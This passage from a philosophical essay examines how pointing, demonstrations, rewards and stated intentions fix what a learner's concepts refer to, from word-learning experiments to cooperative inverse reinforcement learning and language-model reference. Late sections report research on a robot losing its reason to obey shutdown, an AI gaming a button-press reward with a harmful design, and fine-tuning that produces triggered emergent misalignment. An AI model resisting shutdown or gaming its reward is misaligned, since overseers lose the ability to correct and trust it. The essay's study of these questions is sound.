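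Even if models converged completely on the same representations, that would not determine what those representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a model's internal state responds to horses and also to cows in the dark. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "a horse or a cow in the dark" and never be mistaken. If a second model has the same state, the same question arises for both.

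### Naturalness and the earlier cases

A preference for natural properties works well against deliberately artificial rules. It selects green over grue and addition over quus, and a robot with this preference would not expect the operator to start rewarding clean dishes in 2030.

A preference for natural properties does not settle whether Adam's word covers only elephants or all mammals, because the members of each group share real similarities. Reinikainen's proposal does better, but only because it also requires the kind to be the best explanation of what the speaker perceived. In the case of the owner's cups, "no germs on the china" and "no marks on the surface" are both reasonably natural too, and the choice between them depends on the owner's intention to drink from the cups.

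Naturalness may favour the wrong candidate, the reward signal itself. A stored +1 is a pattern of voltages in a memory cell, which we could define fairly briefly in terms of physics. To define "a dirty dish in the sink" in the same terms, we would also have to define people, meals and washing-up. The signal therefore looks more natural on Lewis's measure.

The reward signal can also meet the conditions for a natural latent. Suppose the robot's software keeps the reward in memory and copies it to a log. Either copy determines the number, and once the number is known, neither copy gives any further information about the other. The number is therefore an exact natural latent over the two copies. The dish in the sink may be an approximate natural latent over several camera views, but the theorem does not rank it above the number.

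Lewis could reply that an interpretation must fit how people use the signal as well as favour natural properties. An operator who recognised that a picture of a dish was only a photograph would not press the button for it, which is a good reason to think the press was about dishes. But that reason comes from the operator's dispositions, not from the naturalness of dishes.

### Natural for which observer?

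Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis object that what counts as natural depends on the observer. Temperature summarizes a gas well for people, who deal with gases in bulk, but an observer who wanted to locate one molecule would seem to need a different summary. Models may also agree because they learned from the same sorts of photographs, text and code, which people produced for human purposes. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* says that shared training data fits most of its results better than a fully abstract common representation does. Some human concepts, such as kosher food, might never occur to a mind without the relevant history.

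In the case of the gas, the reply is that the observer has less choice than it seems. Molecules collide chaotically, so tiny measurement errors grow very quickly. After a short time, nobody with realistic instruments can predict the molecule's position better than they could from the temperature, pressure and volume alone. An observer who cares about the molecule therefore has no better summary to use. Observers can also extend their senses, as people did with thermal cameras. An agent that can't foresee which facts it will need has a reason to learn many summaries, including those that other agents use. A large overlap in the summaries that different minds use is therefore likely, though not guaranteed.

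Pointing would work if this operator and this robot found the same features natural, even if other possible minds did not, and both deal with cups and sinks at the same scale. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to observables that both agents model, and the robot receives its reward directly at every step, while the operator sees only the kitchen and the button. The robot therefore has a use for the concept of the number in its memory, which the operator may never have thought about and did not mean to reward.

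## The intention behind a pointing act

People teach words by pointing all the time, even though each act of pointing could refer to many things. A parent says "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past, and within a few years the child uses the word much as the parent does. The parent supplies an intention to talk about dogs, which the Dalmatian and its surroundings do not.

### Having an intention, showing it and stating it

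The parent's intention could fix the referent, so that "dog" referred to dogs because the parent meant dogs. The child can work out that intention from the parent's gaze and tone of voice. But an intention could fix the referent even when the listener can't work it out. Suppose a teacher holds up a red cup and says "red" just as the lights go out. If intentions fix reference, the teacher has referred to the colour, although no pupil can know it.

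A hearer can also identify the right referent without understanding the speaker's intention. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, retell a case from the philosopher Brian Loar. Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning. One evening they are talking about him in front of the television, and neither notices that he is being interviewed on it. Smith turns to the screen and says "He is a stockbroker". Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train, so he has the right person in mind but has not understood Smith. A robot could be right by luck in the same way if it took the reward to be for clearing the table and so put every dirty dish in the sink. If there were also a vase on the table, the robot would wrongly clear that too.

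People often have an intention that they haven't put into words. Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person objects that they didn't mean that sort of game. The objection can be true even if the person had never thought about dice. Likewise, the operator of the household robot may never have thought about socks, but would say at once that they didn't want a dirty sock in the sink. The hybrid theory requires only an unspoken intention of this kind.

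### Carnap's picture

Philosophers have studied the words "this" and "that", called demonstratives, to test whether intentions fix reference. The best-known case comes from David Kaplan's paper "Dthat" (1978). Kaplan imagines that a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung on the wall behind him. Without turning round, he points at the place and says "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century". But somebody has replaced the picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan concluded that he would have said something false about Agnew's picture, because his gesture, rather than his intention, determined what "that" referred to.

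In "Afterthoughts" (1989), Kaplan changed his mind and held that the speaker's "directing intention" fixes the referent. This is the intention to point at an object the speaker sees and has focused on. On this view, the gesture only helps the audience, much as speaking slowly and loudly would. If the speaker's finger strays towards the wrong dog, "that dog" still refers to the dog the speaker was attending to.

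Reimer's *Demonstratives, Demonstrations, and Demonstrata* (1991) defends Kaplan's earlier view against his later one. In one case, a speaker returns to a shared office for her keys and sees them on the desk beside her officemate's keys. She reaches for her own and says "These are mine", but grabs her officemate's. Her officemate can correctly reply that she is wrong. If her directing intention fixed the referent, she would have said something true about her own keys. She could hand back her officemate's keys and insist she had never claimed them, which nobody would accept.

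In another case, a speaker in a park says "That dog is Fido", intending to point out her dog, but sudden paralysis stops her from pointing or even glancing at him. Reimer argues that "that dog" refers to nothing, just as "the dog I'm pointing to" would refer to nothing. This case is less persuasive than the one about the keys, because many people would say that the speaker did refer to Fido and that her listener had no way to tell. People also refer to a noise by saying "That noise is getting worse" without pointing at anything.

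Kaplan called the case of Carnap's picture complex and atypical. Reimer answered that such cases are the natural test, because in ordinary ones the gesture and the intention pick out the same thing.

### The intention a hearer should recognise

Kent Bach replied in *Paving the Road to Reference* (1992) that the keys case involves more than one intention. The speaker wanted to refer to her own keys, but the intention she meant her officemate to recognise was to refer to the keys she had grabbed, because the grabbing was his only clue. If that second intention fixes the referent, "these" refers to the officemate's keys, and an intention still determines the reference. Kaplan likewise expected his audience to look at whatever picture was on the wall behind him, which was a picture of Agnew.

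This reply gives the right answers, but it brings back the question of how the intention gets its content. Kaplan's finger pointed as much at the frame, the glass and the nail as at the picture. He believed the thing behind him was a picture, and he may also have believed it was a painting. If Agnew's picture was a photograph, an intention to refer to "the picture behind me" succeeds, but an intention to refer to "the painting behind me" fails. Nothing in the gesture shows which belief gives the intention its content. The rest of the sentence can't settle it either, because if "that" in "That is a picture" always referred to a picture, nobody could use the sentence to say anything false.

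As a compromise, Reimer (1992) accepts that Kaplan spoke about Agnew's picture, but holds that the speaker's intention determines which of the things within the gesture's range is the referent. Devitt (2021) rejects the appeal to intentions altogether. On his view, a demonstrative refers to an object because the speaker perceives it, and pointing has a separate role that explains the case of Carnap's picture.

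A press of the reward button can miss its target, as the speaker's hand did. Suppose the operator means to reward the robot for the cup but presses two seconds late, just after the robot has thrown away an unopened letter. A program that ties each reward to the latest action will credit throwing away the letter. Kaplan's later view implies that the reward was for the cup, while his earlier view arguably implies that it was for the letter. Bach's reply is harder to apply because it needs a hearer who tries to recognise an intention, which a standard reinforcement learner doesn't do. Designers can partly make up for this. Knox and Stone's TAMER, for example, allows for trainers' reaction time by spreading each response over the learner's recent actions.

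### Attention without concepts

If every intention to refer must contain a description, the regress of headings from the hybrid theory returns. Raftopoulos and Müller try to stop the regress with visual attention, which they think can connect a mind to an object before the mind applies any concept to it.

Their main evidence is an experiment that Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm published in 1988. People watched a display of identical shapes, some of which the experimenters briefly marked. All the shapes then moved independently, and people kept track of the marked ones. Since the shapes were all alike, people must have followed each one by its path through space and time, not by its colour or shape.

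Psychologists explain this with object files, temporary records that the visual system opens for each thing it follows. A file at first records only where the thing is and how it moves, and details such as colour come later. Raftopoulos and Müller distinguish individuating an object, which means tracking it as one separate, lasting thing, from identifying it as a house or a dog. They argue that individuation happens automatically, without concepts or beliefs. A speaker who says "that" can therefore refer to an object without a description of it.

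This account partly resolves the case of Adam and his elephant. An object file tracks a thing that persists, so Adam's attention favours the animal over a one-second slice of it. It usually also favours the whole animal over its ear, although people can choose to attend to an ear. But Adam would open the same file whether he went on to name a species, a class of animals or a colour.

Raftopoulos and Müller claim that attention also fixes the reference of words for natural kinds, such as "water". They rely on Putnam's idea that a speaker points to a sample and the world determines what else is the same liquid. Attention can pick out the sample but not the relevant kind of sameness, because another liquid might resemble the sample in its chemistry, in being drinkable or in being wet. They describe their account as only a first step, and the qua problem remains for kinds.

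Properties are an intermediate case. People can attend to a colour across a whole scene, as when they look for a red coat in a crowd. Someone could perhaps attend to the red of a cup in this way without thinking of it under any concept. That would help answer Wittgenstein's question about pointing to the blue of a vase, though it would not determine whether the new word covered one shade of blue or all of them. It would not help the operator, who wants to single out dirty dishes in the sink. Attention can single out this cup or its whiteness, but "dirty dish" is not something the visual system tracks by itself.

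### How children find the referent

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether young children use a speaker's attention to learn words. She gave a child one new toy and kept another in a bucket. While the child looked at the first toy, Baldwin looked into the bucket and named the toy inside. Later, she asked the child to find the toy with that name. A child who linked the word to the toy they were looking at when they heard it would choose the first toy. Children of about 18 months chose the toy from the bucket, but children a few months younger did not reliably do so.

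In a 1996 study, Baldwin and her colleagues had a speaker name a new toy while each child was looking at it. For some children, the speaker sat in view and looked at the toy, and for others, she was out of sight. Children of 18 to 20 months learned the word only when they could see that the speaker was attending to the toy.

Michael Tomasello and Michelle Barton used actions instead of toys. In their experiment, as Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe it in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, an adult said "Let's glip the doll", did one thing to it and exclaimed "Oops!", then did another and exclaimed "There!" Children took "glip" to mean the second action. The first action came sooner after the word, so the children must have used the adult's reactions to tell a mistake from a success.

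These experiments show that children use evidence about the speaker, but not how they use it. Critics such as Linda Smith argue that a speaker's gaze and voice may direct the child's attention without the child reasoning about anyone's intentions. A voice from out of sight might also distract a child from the toy.

The experiments also concern which object or action the speaker meant, not which aspect of it. The same is true of a model by Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), which learns words by inferring which objects speakers intend to refer to. They assume that every object word names a kind at the level of "dog" or "cup", and explicitly set aside the problem of which aspect the speaker is naming.

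Ellen Markman proposed that children begin with assumptions that narrow down which aspect is meant. They assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part or a property (the whole-object constraint), and that it applies to things of the same kind (the taxonomic constraint). She and Jean Hutchinson taught three-year-olds a new word for an object such as a German shepherd. The children preferred to apply it to a poodle rather than a bone, although dogs and bones go together. In a study by Markman and Gwyn Wachtel, three-year-olds took a new word to name an object rather than one of its noticeable parts.

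Such biases explain quick learning, but children must be able to override them. A child who always assumed that a new word named a whole object would never learn "red" or "tail". Other evidence suggests that some biases are weak or have another source. Maureen Callanan and her colleagues found no robust preference in children for kinds at the level of "dog" over broader or narrower ones.

Children also tend to apply a new word to an object they have no name for. Markman explained this by proposing that children assume each thing has only one name. Another explanation is that the child wonders why the speaker would use a strange word for something familiar. Both explanations predict the same choice, so the choice alone can't show whether the child is reasoning about the speaker.

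Words can narrow the aspect too. In 1978, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had an adult ask children to fetch "the chromium tray, not the blue one", when one tray was blue and the other olive green. Many of the children worked out that "chromium" was a colour, and about half still remembered which colour some five weeks later. The adult never defined the word, but the children could infer from "not the blue one" that it named a colour, as Wittgenstein's hearer could infer from "this number" that a word named a number.

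### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum ask how someone who has seen only Dalmatians called "fep" could conclude that the word doesn't cover all dogs. No example contradicts the broader meaning, but if "fep" meant dogs in general, it would be a suspicious coincidence that the first four examples were all Dalmatians.

Their size principle makes this exact. Suppose the teacher draws n examples at random from the kind h that the word names. If h contains all the examples X, their probability is

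$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

and otherwise it is zero. A smaller kind spreads its probability over fewer things, so it predicts each of its members more strongly.

Suppose a kitchen has 100 dishes, 10 of which are mugs, and an operator shows what belongs in the sink by putting a mug there. If the operator means mugs, the chance of choosing this mug was 1 in 10. If the operator means all dishes, it was 1 in 100, so the example favours mugs by 10 to 1. With three mugs, the chances are 1 in 1,000 for mugs and 1 in 1,000,000 for dishes, which favours mugs by 1,000 to 1.

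The learner multiplies this ratio by the odds it began with. Suppose it originally thought dishes 20 times as likely as mugs. After one mug it still favours dishes by 2 to 1. After two mugs it favours mugs by 5 to 1, and after three by 50 to 1.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea with 22 adults and two groups of 36 children aged three and four. A puppet, Mr Frog, spoke another language, and participants decided which other objects one of his words applied to. The table shows how often the adults and the second group of children applied the word more broadly, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles. It uses the animals as examples.

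| Examples of the word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After seeing three dogs of one breed given the same name, both groups mostly stopped applying the word to other dogs. For the children, the number of different examples mattered, not how often they heard the word. In the condition with one dog, the experimenter named the same toy three times, so each child heard the word three times in both conditions.

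The principle also applies when the candidate meanings overlap but neither contains the other, as with shape and material. Sandeep Prasada and his colleagues showed people a single object with a strange shape, made of an unfamiliar material. People preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word referred to the material. When they saw several identical objects, they switched to "a blicket", as if it referred to the shape. Xu and Tenenbaum attribute the switch to another suspicious coincidence, because random pieces of a material would be unlikely to share one odd shape.

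However, the size principle depends on which kinds the learner considers. If every possible set of objects were equally likely at the start, the best hypothesis would always be the smallest set, containing only the three examples, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by allowing only categories derived from people's judgements of similarity.

Other psychologists dispute how well the account describes children. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that people narrowed the word's meaning when they saw the examples together but not when they saw them one after another, although the formula predicts no difference. Jenkins and colleagues (2015) tested the prediction that children who know more about categories narrow the meaning more, but found that those children applied the word more broadly.

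### When the learner picks the examples

The calculation with mugs assumes that the operator chose the examples because they belonged to the intended kind. If the learner chooses them, the same three mugs are much weaker evidence. A learner who knows only that one mug counts will probably try more mugs to be safe, whatever the word means. Every hypothesis that contains the mugs then predicts the answer "yes" equally well:

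$$P(\text{yes to all} \mid h) = 1$$

The odds therefore stay where the original example left them, and more mugs of the learner's choosing don't change them.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with computer-drawn objects. In one condition, the experimenter named three similar objects. In the other, she named one and offered children a sticker if they could point to two more. The children picked similar objects, and she confirmed that they were right. Children in both conditions saw essentially the same examples, but those who had picked two themselves applied the word more broadly. Adults did the same.

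The original samples were small, with 14 adults and 24 children. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, the psychologists Molly Lewis and Michael Frank (2016) repeated the experiment with adults four times online and once in person. They measured the difference between conditions with Cohen's d, on which 0.5 usually counts as a medium effect. The original values were 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, with wide margins of error. The replications gave 0.17, 0.33, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71, and only the two largest were statistically significant. Combining all seven results gave an estimate of 0.53, about a third of the original value for adults.

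The effect went in the same direction every time, so it is probably real. Lewis and Frank recruited 500 people for the largest replication but could use the answers of only 347. The last two replications used objects that varied less within each narrow category, which might explain their larger effects, but Lewis and Frank say their data don't establish this.

Related experiments support the general idea. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), 15-month-olds watched an experimenter take squeaking blue balls out of a box. Infants were less likely to expect a yellow ball to squeak if most of the balls in the box were yellow, as though they thought the experimenter had picked the blue ones on purpose. In an experiment by Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues, a teacher showed children one function of a toy.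 Those children discovered fewer of its other functions than children who saw someone trigger the same function by accident. The children who were taught seem to have assumed that the teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

This distinction matters for rewards because in ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot picks the examples and the operator only comments on them. If the robot carries three mugs to the sink and receives three rewards, it has learned very little about whether plates belong there too. A robot that applied the size principle would wrongly conclude that plates probably don't belong there. In a demonstration, the operator picks the examples, so the robot can learn from what the operator left out. Three demonstrations with the same mugs and sink can therefore justify a different conclusion from three rewards, even if the operator's intention is the same.

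### Teaching by demonstration

People who demonstrate a task don't always intend to teach it. Someone might simply be washing up while the robot watches. Mark Ho and his colleagues examined the difference in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). In their model, a person who is just doing a task chooses behaviour that earns a high reward. A person who is showing it prefers behaviour from which an observer would infer the right reward function:

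$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha}$$

Here τ is the demonstration, R is the reward function the person has in mind, and a larger α means the person tries harder to be informative. The probability on the right is the observer's confidence in R after seeing τ.

In their experiments, people moved a character across coloured tiles to a goal. Some colours were safe and others cost points. People who were asked to show someone else which colours were safe were more likely than people who only wanted a good score to step on safe tiles they could have avoided. These detours didn't help them reach the goal, but they showed an observer that the tiles were harmless. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program also inferred the rewards better from the people who were showing, even though it didn't account for their intention to teach.

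An operator who walks over the kitchen mat in order to teach is drawing attention to it, much as if they had pointed at it. An observer who knows this can ask why, but, as with pointing, still needs a set of possible answers. In the experiment, everyone already knew that the colours were what mattered.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan made this exchange part of the robot's objective in 2016. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants and which only the person knows. Both try to maximise

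$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where s is the situation, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The robot has no separate reward signal to collect. It treats the person's behaviour as evidence about θ, and the person knows that the robot does so.

One of their examples shows why the best demonstration may differ from the best way to do the task. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

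| Person makes | Value of person's items | Robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

A person working alone would make two staples. When the robot is watching, the person does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, because this shows the robot that the person values the two almost equally. The robot draws this conclusion only if it expects the person to be teaching.

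CIRL explains precisely how an intention can guide a learner without anybody stating it. But the designer tells the robot in advance what θ could be, that the person cares about paperclips and staples, and which objects those are. CIRL therefore explains how the robot can discover which of several known alternatives the person intends, but not what makes θ an intention about staples.

### When the model of the teacher is wrong

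A robot that assumes people are teaching it will read lessons into behaviour that was never meant to teach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot is undecided about whether it may walk on the kitchen mat, and it sees the operator walk round the mat three times. If the mat is forbidden, the operator always avoids it. If the mat is safe, an operator who is just washing up avoids it half the time, by chance, while one who is trying to teach avoids it only a tenth of the time.

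| What the robot assumes | Odds that the mat is forbidden, after one trip | After three trips |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is just washing up | 2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| The operator is teaching | 10 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Even if the mat is safe and the operator isn't thinking about the robot, there is a one-in-eight chance that the operator will walk around the mat three times in a row. A robot that expected the operator to be teaching it would then be almost certain, wrongly, that the mat was unsafe.

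In 2019, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved that, in games where a person and a robot share a reward, it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is just doing the task than to assume that the person is teaching. If the person is in fact teaching, the robot misses some information, but it loses less than a robot that wrongly assumes teaching. Their tests on human data also suggested that the assumption of teaching is fragile.

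Even people who are trying to teach don't follow the standard model exactly. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people made up sequences, called necklaces, to teach a learner the patterns that recur in them. A model that selected examples by their effect on the learner's beliefs matched people better than one that selected examples only for simplicity. But people's necklaces were still simpler than that model's, and adding a penalty for complexity did not fully remove the difference. A learner that relied on the model would infer things from some of these simpler necklaces that the teacher never intended.

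The robot can also be wrong about what the person might want. If the paperclip robot's list of possible values for θ leaves out the person's wish to save wire, no demonstration can convey that wish, and the robot will attribute the person's behaviour to something on the list. More evidence may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such errors can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot normally obeys because the command is evidence that it has misunderstood what the person wants. If its model of the person is wrong, it may conclude that the command contains no new information and carry on.

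## Adding a stated intention to examples and rewards

An operator could prevent many of these misunderstandings by stating their intention, for example by pressing the button and adding, "That was for putting the dirty dish in the sink." The robot then no longer has to infer the operator's meaning from three mugs or a detour round the kitchen mat. But the words have to refer to something too, and a robot that understands them may still pursue a different goal.

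### The regress of descriptions

According to the following argument, it is self-defeating to claim that pointing without a description never selects one aspect of a thing.

1. A pointing act selects one aspect of what it indicates only if a description accompanies it.
2. A description selects an aspect only if its terms already have referents.
3. A term gets its referent either from a pointing act or from a description in other terms.
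4. Every description therefore depends on an earlier description.
5. Nobody has an endless series of earlier descriptions to draw on.

It follows that no description ever selects anything, and so no pointing act does either.

If the operator learned the word "dish" from someone who held up a plate, that person needed a description to exclude the plate's colour and shape. If the operator learned it from a definition, such as "a container for serving food", something must also fix what "container" and "food" refer to. Thinking the sentence silently instead of saying it doesn't help, because a thought about dishes also needs something to make it about dishes. Circular definitions don't help either, since all the words in the circle could shift their referents together, as "Cup", "Plate" and "Spoon" did in the three-object kitchen. A further sentence about how words refer would be just more theory,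 because its own words would also need something to fix what they refer to.

People do refer to dishes, so at least one premise is false. Rejecting premise 1 means giving up the claim about pointing. Someone who wants to keep that claim will probably reject premise 3 and say that something else determines what some words refer to, perhaps the biological function of perception or a community's habit of correcting misuse. They then have to explain why the same thing could not determine what a button press refers to, for example in the family that shares the button and argues about when to press it.

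LaCroix points out that people can combine words to convey their goals as specifically as they like, whereas a button can only be pressed or not pressed. This is a good reason to expect language to convey an objective better than rewards do, but it doesn't show that a press without words refers to nothing.

### Choosing among candidates

A description has an easier job if something else has already supplied the candidates. Keith Donnellan gave a well-known example of a guest at a party who asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The man's glass contains water, but the guest has still asked about him, because he is the only person nearby who seems to fit. If C is the set of candidates and fit(d, c) measures how well description d suits candidate c, the description selects

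$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \text{fit}(d, c)$$

The intended candidate only has to fit better than its rivals. It doesn't have to fit perfectly.

A description can therefore be partial. The household robot's first reward fitted 1,023 rules built from ten features. If the operator had said "I don't mind how you carried it, when you did it or whether I was there", three features would have dropped out and left 2⁷ − 1 = 127 rules, without the operator mentioning dishes, dirt or sinks. After six events, the robot still couldn't tell from the rewards whether the rule was "a dirty dish in the sink" or "a dirty dish in the sink while the operator watches". The operator's remark would have ruled out the second.

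A description can also work when it is partly wrong, which helps the hybrid theory of dubbing. If the heading "animal" only has to fit one candidate better than the others, it can succeed even when the cats are really demons, because a demon that looks and behaves like a cat fits "animal" better than its whiskers or its colour do. The drawback is that naming will rarely fail, so "Key sparrow" would name the robots.

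Vague words fail when the possible meanings are similar. The owner of the enamelled cups had already used the word "clean", which fits both "no germs on the china" and "no marks on the surface". Even a vague description also relies on words that already refer to something. "Colour" has to separate colours from shapes before it can help anyone learn "sepia". The reply requires less of the first words, but it doesn't explain how they came to refer at all.

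### Do a language model's words refer?

A person who explains a reward to another person can rely on a shared language. Many AI systems now take instructions as text, but they learned language mostly from text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form lacks the connection between form and communicative intent that gives words their meaning. If so, the operator's explanation would mean nothing to such a system.

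Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 with an externalist argument, according to which a word's referent depends on facts outside the speaker's head. They imagine that Luke reads an article containing one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, yet he has said something about him. They argue that this is because the name traces back to Peano through other people's uses of it. The words in a language model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer in the same way.

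They also use Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, XYZ. Even before anybody knew chemistry, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The liquid each community had dealt with can explain this difference, but the speakers' beliefs about its composition can't.

In his 2025 reply, *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag objects that this explains too little. He relies on the idea that an explanation has to account for why one thing happened *rather than* another. Suppose John developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and two other people did not. Untreated syphilis explains the difference if John was the only one who had it. In the same way, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because XYZ played no part in that history. But it doesn't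 explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every sample people called "water" contained oxygen.

The qua problem also arises for a word's whole history. Ostertag considers a repair in which ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word "water" to pure samples of H₂O and never to pure samples of oxygen. For this to work, we have to pick out the right subset of chemists' remarks, because a chemist who asks for a glass of water will accept impure water. Chemists' standards also vary in the laboratory, where they care about the isotopes in water for some experiments but not for a warm bath. A theory that uses only causal history has no obvious way to choose among these uses.

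The objection applies as much to human words as to a model's. An externalist could answer that people have already somehow fixed what "oxygen" refers to, and that the model only borrows that reference. Ostertag's other argument addresses this borrowing. In Kripke's account, a borrower must *intend* to keep the name's referent, and it is unclear whether a language model has such intentions. Ostertag accepts that the model's words could refer if it does have them, or if borrowing turns out not to require them. He concludes only that the easy route to reference fails, not that the words don't refer.

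Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask the same question about a system that doesn't produce sentences. In their example from *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021), a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find out from the network's calculations, because with different training data the same starting program could have ended up predicting people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever begin their answer by removing from Kripke's theory the parts that apply only to humans. On the resulting theory, the number gets its meaning from the system's causal history.

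That history raises the distal–proximal problem. Programmers trained SmartCredit to match scores that human assessors had given to millions of old cases. Its output could be about whether Lucie will repay a loan or about the score an assessor would have given her, much as the reporter in the vault could describe the diamond or a person's belief about it.

Cappelen and Dever are more cautious about familiar-looking output in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. A system that prints an English sentence might be using it to express content for which English has no words. They imagine an AI system that studies falling lifespans and identifies a crucial factor by pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. People might learn the new category from such examples, but they would have to work out which aspect of them matters.

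In 2026 Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set out conditions for reference in response to what they call the vector grounding problem, which is how the vectors (lists of numbers) a language model computes with could be about anything outside the model. According to the summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), they distinguish the connection between a representation and a thing from links to the senses, relations among words, understanding between speakers, and stored knowledge. They say a system can refer without direct contact with the world, but that relations among words are not enough. A model's internal state has to carry information about a thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

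The second condition resembles Neander's account of the frog, with training in place of evolution. It leaves some doubt about a model trained only to predict text. A state that tracks facts about dishes helps the model predict what people write about dishes, so the state's function could concern either the dishes or the writing. Training that scores answers for their truth gives a better reason to think the function concerns the dishes, provided the scorers are right.

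Rhee thinks it is misleading to search for a link between one word and one thing. We judge whether other people refer to Paris by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions and accept corrections, not by inspecting their minds. He concludes that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human practice through text. The ability to distinguish cases, answer questions and accept corrections is also an operator's practical test of whether an explanation will be useful.

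### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Suppose a model's words do refer, and it understands the operator perfectly. In a discussion of the pointers problem, a critic asked Wentworth why this would not be enough, since an advanced AI system will surely know what people mean by English words. Wentworth described an AI trained to maximise how often he pushes a button. He tells it that he will push the button if it designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he means, but it uses the sentence as information about when he will push the button. It may therefore still give him a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until he has pushed it.

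The critic thought this mixed two problems, finding what a phrase corresponds to and getting a system to care about it. A person and an alien could talk until they agreed on what human happiness is, and the alien might still not care about it. How much a description achieves then depends on the listener. An alien that obeys any command it understands needs only a precise sentence, but one that learns by conditioning also needs examples. Wentworth replied that each method still has to indicate the right thing and nothing else. Another participant doubted that understanding is so easy to reach. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient way to produce power, while a person's concept includes the safety precautions.

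The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. The fusion example shows that a model could understand added words without changing, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

The best-known comparison comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned finished language models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family.

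One control used secure code. Another kept the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made it possible to explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions.

The same code therefore had different effects depending on the purpose given with it. Besides singling out an aspect of the code, the purpose changed the example from one of deceiving a user to one of helping a user.

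In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the educational version. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 from different random starting points and asked each one eight open-ended questions 100 times. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, as before. When they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles in this way, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

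Four of the five authors had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication, but it does change the interpretation. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had tied the bad behaviour to messages that mention a teaching purpose, rather than simply making the examples harmless.

Features other than stated purposes can play this role. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

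### Two traits that always occur together

Two groups found at about the same time that a sentence in the training data can control which features of the data a model learns. They agreed to call this technique inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote every answer to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 replied to other kinds of question in Spanish capitals too.

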